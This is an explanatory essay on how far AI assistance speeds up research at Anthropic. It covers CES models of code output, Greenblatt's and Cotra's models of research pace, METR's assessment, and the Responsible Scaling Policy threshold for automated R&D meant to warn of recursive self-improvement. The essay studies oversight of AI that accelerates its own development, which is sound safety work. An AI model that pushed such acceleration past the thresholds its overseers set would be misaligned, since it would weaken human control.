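Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, and research may not work like that. If extra code is nearly useless without more thinking to go with it, the elasticity is lower. If researchers can test ten ideas instead of working out which one is best, it is higher. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function covers both possibilities:

Y = [β · c^ρ + (1 − β) · n^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

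Here σ is the elasticity, ρ is a convenient way of writing it, and the other symbols are as before. As σ approaches 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas.

Suppose AI makes coding g times as fast, and researchers then redivide their time so as to get the most research done. The uplift U is

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

and the share of their time that they now spend on coding is β · g^(σ−1) / U^(σ−1). Code output rises by a factor M, which equals the speed-up g multiplied by the change in coding time (the new share divided by β). This simplifies to

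M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Outsiders don't know g, but they do know that M is 8. For each value of σ, only one combination of g and U then fits both equations. Kwa's results with β at 0.5 include these:

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

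The uplift hardly changes between 0.5 and 2, although researchers would spend their time very differently. At 0.5, coding is so fast that they cut it to 17% of their time and do about 1.7 times as much of everything else. At 2, they spend most of the day coding and do only a third as much other work, but the extra code largely makes up for that loss. Producing eight times as much code requires a higher speed-up when the code is harder to use.

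This stability is partly a coincidence. Near σ = 1, the effect of the elasticity on the uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, close to the eightfold rise in code output. If code output had risen 20-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 at an elasticity of 2. The method will therefore become less precise if agents keep writing more code.

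### How low the elasticity can be

Kwa can rule out an elasticity of zero, which would mean that code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work by moving the coding half of their day to it. They would then have no use for more than twice as much code, so they would not have written eight times as much.

He also thinks it reasonable to assume that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of people's time. If so, the elasticity is at least 0.5. The transcripts that METR (2026) analysed fit this assumption, since the largest speed-up among the seven METR staff was about 13. A speed-up of 12.5 would put the elasticity at 0.7. But the transcripts are from January 2026 and predate the models that Anthropic's staff were using in the spring.

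Inferring the elasticity from what researchers do requires assuming that they do what is best for their research. One could instead start with an estimate of the elasticity and question that assumption. An estimate from GitHub data puts the elasticity in software production at only 0.25. At that elasticity, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast to explain an eightfold rise in code, which is hard to believe. Someone who trusts the estimate could conclude instead that Anthropic's staff produce more code than their research can use. If coding were ten times as fast, for example, the CES equations imply that researchers should want only about three times as much code, and that their uplift would be 2.0.

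### High-stakes and low-stakes code

Counting all lines equally is another simplification. AI probably speeds up writing a script for drawing charts much more than it speeds up writing code for a large training run, where mistakes are expensive and people check the work carefully. Kwa's more detailed version therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, with a low elasticity of substitution between them (0.5), and keeps total coding time at half the job. In this version, the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so a 27-fold speed-up on low-stakes code would mean a 3-fold speed-up on high-stakes code.

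The remaining unknown is how researchers divided their coding time before AI. If they split it evenly, AI must speed up low-stakes coding by a factor of 22.6 and high-stakes coding by a factor of 2.8 to raise total lines eightfold. Researchers would then write about 12 times as much low-stakes code as before, but only about 4 times as much high-stakes code. Because the research needs both, this increase is only as useful as a 6.2-fold rise, approximately, in both kinds of code. The uplift is therefore √6.2, or 2.49.

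The uplift is 2.33 if low-stakes work used to take 90% of coding time, and 2.66 if it took 30%. Kwa considers shares outside 30% to 90% implausible, because a lower share would require low-stakes coding to be more than 45 times as fast, and a higher one would leave too little time for code review and large experiments. Since the cube root is an assumption, the range of 2.33 to 2.66 understates the uncertainty in the result.

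### Wordier code

All of these versions assume that a line of code does as much as it used to, but part of the eightfold rise may be unnecessary code.

Kwa's best evidence comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which ten of the developers completed tasks both with and without AI. They added about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, the real rise in code is 8/1.83, or about 4.4-fold. The simple case then gives an uplift of 2.1, and the version with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08. This correction alone makes it doubtful that the uplift exceeded 2.

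Kwa himself calls the 1.83 figure sketchy. Its interval is wide, and the developers used models from early 2025. Using the trial's other measure instead, 47% more lines relative to a task's forecast size, would leave a 5.4-fold rise and an uplift of 2.3 in the simple case.

The timing of the increase at Anthropic suggests that padding does not explain most of it. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code in the first of those quarters, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced. So padding could account for much of the initial rise to 2.5, but probably not for the more than threefold rise since then. He is not very confident of this, because people who merge code faster than they can read it may stop noticing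 how long it is.

### Code that adds little

Researchers may also be writing code that works but hardly matters. Kwa gives examples of work at METR that nobody would have done by hand, such as diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

The CES function already allows for some of this, because each extra piece of code adds less than the one before. A further discount is justified only if people write more low-value code than the function predicts. Kwa also argues that low-value code can't be worthless. AI makes most people at METR less than 25 times as fast at writing it, yet they still choose to write it. Low-value code that would have taken an hour without AI should therefore be worth at least 4% as much as an hour of the core code they would have written by hand. But 4% is a very low floor,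 and the argument again assumes that people spend their time sensibly.

In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would have done otherwise. These tasks could still be useful, since they could include experiments that used to take too long to set up.

Data from other companies give more reason for doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared software teams at 718 firms, some of which adopted coding agents earlier than others or not at all. Agents raised lines written by 30%, but finished tasks rose by 12% at most, and perhaps not at all. Under Kwa's simple formula, 30% more code would mean 14% more output (√1.30 ≈ 1.14), slightly above the 12% limit. Because these firms make ordinary software and Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall to slow code review, the gap between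 code and output could be smaller or larger at an AI laboratory.

Nate Rush, who helped run METR's 2025 trial, thinks these problems are serious enough to undermine the conclusion. In a comment that Kwa published with the analysis, Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but objects to concluding so much from one metric. If code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than 8-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

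That is close to an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), he puts the uplift at about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering, after allowing for low-value extra tasks.

### Where the time and the code go

Kwa's method depends on researchers dividing their time in the way that produces the most research, which they may not do. Supervising agents can be more fun than writing a difficult paper, and a company may encourage its staff to use AI whether or not it helps. Kwa points out that the developers who misjudged how much AI helped them in METR's 2025 trial had less experience with it than Anthropic's staff. But he expects misused time to distort the count more as agents improve, because each wasted hour will produce more code.

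The eightfold figure is also an average, which a few heavy users can raise a lot. Suppose one person in ten merges 50 times as much code as before and everyone else merges 3.3 times as much. The average is still about 8, but applying the simple formula to each person separately gives an average uplift of 2.35 instead of 2.83.

Anthropic also counts people who don't do research, because it includes anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, even those who build its products. A better app for customers may be worth a lot to the company without helping it train the next model. If code output has grown mostly in product teams, the researchers' uplift is lower than the company-wide figure implies. Kwa mentions this possibility but doesn't adjust for it. Rush considers who is counted more important than Kwa does.

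### Reasons for a higher figure

Some of Kwa's assumptions make the estimate too low, mainly the assumption that AI helps only with coding. Claude also reads papers, analyses results and drafts documents, and if it makes this other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. For the fourfold gain in Anthropic's March poll to be consistent with eight times as much code, Claude would have to make the other work twice as fast (√(8 × 2) = 4), which is a lot but not absurd.

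The count of merged code also leaves out useful scripts that people run only once. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from October 2025, points this out and adds that AI was probably writing a larger share of those scripts than of merged code. Researchers use many such scripts, so their total code output may have grown more than eightfold.

Finally, the eightfold increase in code is an average for a quarter in which output was rising quickly. Kwa extends the trend to more than tenfold by the end of June, which gives an uplift of at least 3.2 in the simple model. Anthropic's models have improved since then, but Cotra's estimate of about tenfold uplift for November would still require far more than a continued rise in code. In the simple model, it would require, for example, 25 times as much code and four times as much of everything else.

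### Data that would narrow the range

Anthropic could resolve several of these disagreements with records it already has or could easily collect. A log of how researchers spend their time would help to estimate the elasticity. σ is close to 1 if coding still takes about as much of the day as it did before AI, and lower if it takes much less. Separate code counts for research and product teams would show whose output has grown. The company could measure wordiness by having a model delete every line it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do.

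Greenblatt considers better measurement hard but feasible, and says that evidence of a much higher uplift would make him expect powerful AI substantially sooner.

METR has since seen some of the internal evidence. Anthropic shared a wide range of data, including its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Publishing the redacted material might not end the argument, because much of it had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read it.

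An experiment can estimate uplift without counting code. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. It randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

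Kwa's simple formula gives almost the same number. Anthropic probably had Opus 4.6 internally by the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. The later rise from 2.5 to 8 times implies that researcher uplift grew by a factor of √(8/2.5), or about 1.8. But METR's task consists largely of coding, and for a task that was all coding, the formula would give a gain closer to the full 3.2-fold rise in code. The pilot could therefore also mean that lines of code overstate the gain. The pilot covers only one task, and because every participant used AI, it can't measure the uplift over working without AI. Adding a third group without AI could make that possible, and eight hours without AI may put off fewer people than METR's second trial did.

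## From faster researchers to faster research: the total factor speed-up

If every researcher at Anthropic worked 2.83 times as fast, as in Kwa's simple estimate from code counts, the company's research would still speed up by less than that, because research also needs compute, and making researchers faster doesn't add any. The total factor speed-up accounts for this by measuring how much AI raises the overall pace of research. If a laboratory would make 12 months of progress in a year without AI and makes 15 months' worth with it, its total factor speed-up is 1.25, or 25%.

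That figure does not depend on how much the laboratory spends on AI agents. But economists count the agents as an input when they measure total factor productivity, so the agents' cost could cancel out the gain.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive estimated that coding models gave a total factor speed-up of maybe 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel had asked why AI companies kept overtaking one another if having the best coding model was such an advantage. Amodei replied that a 5% gain was too small to notice, and that AI help was only now becoming one of several factors that mattered. He expected the speed-up to keep growing, but said that, because of Amdahl's law, the company would have to remove the remaining bottlenecks.

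This was a personal guess, and Amodei did not explain how he arrived at it. It measures something different from the survey in Anthropic's system card from the same month, in which the median employee reported a doubling of productivity. His figure is lower, and a simple model shows how far apart the two should be.

### Faster researchers with the same chips

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research starts from a case that is easy to agree on. If employees worked X times as fast and also had X times as much compute for experiments, research would go X times as fast. His rule for what happens when only one of the two grows is

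pace of algorithmic research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is researcher uplift and C is the factor by which compute for experiments has grown. The exponents add to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If compute stays the same (C = 1), an uplift of 2.83 gives a pace of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. To double the pace with the same compute, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast (2^(1/0.55)).

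The loss comes from the need to test ideas. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that promising ideas have to be shown to work at scale, which takes compute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that when AI cuts the set-up of an experiment to an afternoon, the researcher may still have to wait for a training run. Faster researchers still help, because they can think longer about each experiment before running it.

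The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, and he also considers a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace by 2.07. With 0.3, the same uplift multiplies it by only 1.37, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 10.

### From better algorithms to better models

Algorithmic research is only part of AI progress, because companies also train their models on more chips. Effective compute combines both. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic part in his model, so

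overall speed-up = ⅔ × speed-up of algorithmic research + ⅓

An uplift of 4 makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast, but overall AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would require algorithmic research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt's understanding is that the uplift would need to be about 8 in the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

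Greenblatt's estimate of uplift in April 2026 was 1.55. In his model this makes overall progress 18% faster, which is within Amodei's range of 15–20%. The doubling that Anthropic's staff reported in February would make it about 30% faster. If Amodei was talking about overall progress, his guess implies an uplift of roughly 1.4 to 1.6, somewhat less than the doubling his staff reported.

Greenblatt's rule is a Cobb-Douglas function, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If compute is harder to replace, progress slows down much more as uplift grows. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the rule becomes

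pace of algorithmic research = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45)

Under this version even infinitely fast researchers could not get beyond 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times the old pace, without more compute.

| Researcher uplift | Algorithmic research, Greenblatt's rule | Overall AI progress, Greenblatt's rule | Algorithmic research, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 1.55 |
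| 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 3.55 | 2.70 | 1.98 |

The two versions give almost the same result at an uplift of 1.55, so experience with early coding agents could hardly have shown which is right. They differ by nearly a factor of two at an uplift of 10. Greenblatt thinks research is closer to the Cobb-Douglas case, and applies his rule only to increases of less than about 30-fold.

Anthropic was more pessimistic in April. It estimated that doubling overall progress by making staff faster would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. The observed uplift was about 4, so the required uplift would be around 40. In a Cobb-Douglas model, this implies a labour exponent of only about 0.19, so a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

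Greenblatt finds this hard to believe and expects that an uplift of 40 would do much more than double progress. He wants Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it, since the company uses it to decide how worried to be. But he allows that if survey answers reflect general enthusiasm more than a definite quantity, Anthropic may only have meant that progress will double by the time its staff answer "40".

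### Cotra's argument in reverse

Greenblatt starts with the uplift and calculates the pace. In November 2026 Cotra went the other way, starting from a faster pace and asking how large an uplift would explain it. She was giving her own opinion, not METR's, and had not seen the unredacted version of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Her argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, as METR found, and AI is now the main reason.
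2. Better algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3.
3. Labour is only one input to algorithmic progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the uplift has to be the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may be about 10.

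The range in the second step can arise from different assumptions about how much of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithms. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, two years' growth happens in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years' worth of tripling, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. If algorithms supplied two thirds of the original growth instead of half, as Greenblatt assumes, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

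The third step uses a Cobb-Douglas function with both exponents at 0.5. Squaring 2.5 and 3 gives 6.25 and 9, but Cotra's range starts at 4 because she first widens the previous range to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

The fourth step accounts for research getting harder over time. Before AI helped much, laboratories offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips, and progress stayed steady. At twice the pace, they use up ideas faster, but the human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference. Suppose that several months of faster progress have made ideas 25% harder to find than they would otherwise be. Maintaining the pace then takes 25% more research input. With a labour exponent of 0.5, supplying this through labour alone requires an uplift about 1.56 (1.25²) times as large. An uplift of 6.25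 would have to rise to 9.8, close to Cotra's figure of 10.

Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

Cotra's 10 and Greenblatt's 3.5 are closer than they look, because an uplift of 3.5 doubles only algorithmic progress. In Greenblatt's model, doubling all AI progress takes an uplift of 5.3, or 6.25 if his labour exponent is lowered from 0.55 to Cotra's 0.5. The rest of the gap comes from Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which Greenblatt leaves out because he calculates the pace at a single moment. He also helped Cotra with her modelling.

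### Where the argument could fail

The result depends heavily on the doubling in the first step. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, an overall speed-up of 1.3 would require an uplift of only 2.1, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, while a speed-up of 3 would require an uplift of 16.

AI may also have caused only part of the doubling. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets as an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. AI would then have to make algorithmic progress about twice as fast, and the required uplift would fall from 6.25 to 4.2.

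Cotra also treats faster growth in AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, as faster growth in effective compute. Anthropic computes the index from benchmark scores, which need not rise in step with effective compute. If recent training happened to suit the benchmarks, the index could rise twice as fast with a smaller improvement in algorithms than Cotra's assumption implies.

Many people object that compute will hold AI research back however fast the researchers become. In Greenblatt's calculation, the more compute limits research, the smaller the speed-up. But Cotra starts from a speed-up that has already happened, so for her a tighter limit means that the uplift must be larger. If the limit is tight enough, no uplift is sufficient. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, faster researchers alone could at most double algorithmic progress, and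 she needs a factor of 2.5. Anyone who accepts METR's findings therefore has to reject a limit this tight or conclude that AI has also made compute more productive.

AI has probably somewhat increased how much useful experimentation each chip yields. Agents write kernels that run faster, and they can catch bugs before a run wastes chips. If each chip now yields 1.5 times as much useful experimentation, the uplift needed to make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast drops from 6.25 to 4.2. Cotra's model counts such savings as faster labour, even though they don't require anyone to work or think faster.

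Compute could still become a tighter limit later. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how well this finding would hold up if uplift doubled again. If diminishing returns are mild, the allowance for harder ideas should be small too, and the present uplift would be closer to 6 than to 10.

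The speed-up is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April estimate that doubling progress takes an uplift of around 40-fold. Even the roughly 12-fold gain that staff report informally would be far too small. So either AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or Anthropic's estimate is too high.

An uplift of 4 to 6 requires fewer assumptions than one of 10. Even that range is far above Greenblatt's April estimate, and above his private estimate of 1.7, which the AI Futures Project cites. Mowshowitz adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Newer models may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's staff were using much stronger ones by October.

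### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Doubling the pace of AI progress has practical consequences for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, includes a threshold for automated research. In April, Anthropic said a model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace to roughly two years of progress in one.

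The threshold is meant as an early warning of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic therefore does not count acceleration that comes from more staff or chips. It also does not assume that doubling each person's output doubles progress, for the reasons Greenblatt's rule illustrates.

Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It estimated that the overall speed-up from AI assistance was less than twofold. Its models were already improving faster than before, but after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains to human research.

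The company also argued that any AI contribution to Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so it would be evidence that those models speed up research, not that the new one does. Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. He considers this a minor to moderate flaw in the assessment.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's research ability was on the expected trend and well below that of the company's human engineers. Anthropic later said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either. Both statements are about what a model can do, which is easier to test than how much faster the whole company is working.

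According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

### METR's review of the August report

METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

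METR's point is fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be equally true of a speed-up of 1.2, which calls for much less concern. But 1.97 comes from a single indicator, and Anthropic had some reason to think its estimate was too high. The estimate is evidence that the company was near the threshold, but it is too uncertain to show which side the company was on.

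METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger is high.

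Anthropic remained cautious in its public figures for a while. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. In early November, it told investors in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If Amodei's February estimate of 15–20% measured the same thing, AI's contribution had grown much faster than the gradual steps he described then, from 10% to 20%, 25% and 40%. But he was guessing at the effect of coding models, while the later figures draw on indicators of the company's overall pace.

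Cotra believes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by the time METR published its assessment. She relies on the wording of the policy in force since July, which applies if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if this is plausibly due to the automation of research. If AI alone had sped up progress by 1.7 times, as Lifland and colleagues calculate, it would not meet a strict requirement that AI itself double the pace. The July wording could still apply, because it requires the overall pace to double but only requires AI to be a plausible cause.

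## Whether model capabilities are improving faster, and how much is due to AI

Anthropic's threshold and Cotra's argument both depend on the claims that AI models are improving faster than before and that AI is the reason. Test scores can support the first claim. The second is harder to establish because nobody can observe how fast the models would have improved without AI's help.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

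A single benchmark can't show a trend over several years, because early models all score close to zero on a hard benchmark and later models all score close to 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different papers. A statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each test a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit the known results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

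chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. With one more unit of ability it succeeds 73% of the time, and with two more units 88%. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to connect them. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

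The spacing of the scores therefore depends on the formula, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same step as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different formula could space the models differently and make a straight trend curve. So if scores start to rise twice as fast, models aren't necessarily gaining real ability twice as fast.

Anthropic's internal version, AECI, also covers models that the company hasn't released. OpenAI has its own index, the OpenAI ECI. It lists the index among its research outputs, along with lines of code and experiments, but of the three only the index measures the models themselves.

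### Measuring a change of pace

The simplest way to test for an acceleration is to fit two straight lines that meet at a break:

score = s + r·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is time, t₀ is the date of the break, s is the starting score and r is the old rate of progress. After the break the rate is r + c, so the acceleration is (r + c)/r.

Public scores show how sensitive this ratio can be. Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 at the end of March 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in early March 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 on 9 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is about 23 points a year, 1.5 times the earlier rate.

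But the interval for GPT-5.4 Pro's score runs from 156.1 to about 161. The acceleration is 2.1 if the true score is at the bottom of that interval, but there is hardly any (1.1) if it is at the top. A fit to many models is steadier than this three-point comparison, but it still depends on the choice of models and the placement of the break.

Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the scores and their margins of error. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes the new method, which allows direct comparisons between models. For example, it gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so it doesn't explain the faster rise.

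### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, draws on much more data than outsiders normally see. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on staffing, AI use, training compute and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models was still restricted.

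METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, puts the current trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

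Mowshowitz says the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The later internal models also don't fit the explanation that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at the old rate, which one could argue from the public models alone.

dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data quite well. In that case, the lasting acceleration would be smaller than 1.9, because a jump adds to the score only once.

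METR's alternative analyses give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. When it includes models from all developers, the acceleration is 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of its recent rise only makes up for that. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make its scores a better guide to real progress.

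METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times is also plausible. This judgement also draws on the other evidence METR saw. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, such as those with clearly right or wrong answers. Models could be improving more slowly at work where success is harder to define.

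### What Anthropic redacted

METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and say whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

The public can therefore examine the AECI estimate but not the full case for "about twice as fast". Cotra notes that the redactions cover a wide range of other evidence for the acceleration, as well as METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. So readers can't check why METR settled near 2 when its own analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, or how it judged AI's share of the acceleration.

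The redacted evidence might be stronger than the published evidence, and Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying this. But much of the redacted evidence is open to more than one interpretation, so it would be a mistake to assume that it is conclusive.

### An earlier acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether model capabilities were improving faster, using four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, a coding test called WeirdML V2, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person.

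A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still be useless for prediction, so Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted later data. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process.

Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. Across those three, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

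*METR Time Horizons* describes a similar change in the time horizon alone. The horizon used to double every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year), but since 2024 it has doubled about every three and a half months (roughly tenfold a year).

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for these conditions. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Other fields may not have seen the same acceleration.

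The acceleration Epoch AI found differs from the one METR found at Anthropic. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Popst argues that this was at least 18 months before AI coding tools sped up any researchers. If that is even roughly right, the pace of progress can double for reasons unrelated to AI doing research.

METR's baseline runs until October 2025, so it already includes about a year of reasoning models, and the 1.9 would be a second acceleration. Epoch AI's test gives little support for a second one, since a straight line was enough to fit reasoning models up to April 2026. But its data ended before the models of that summer and autumn were released. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models, though Bogaart and colleagues treat this cautiously because it is a single data point.

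Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a measure that doesn't rely on benchmarks. In November 2026 its chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) and proposed that all developers report theirs. He acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety standards were urgent enough to justify it.

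Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. The model reads a text it hasn't seen before and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens, then

loss = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over all tokens)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

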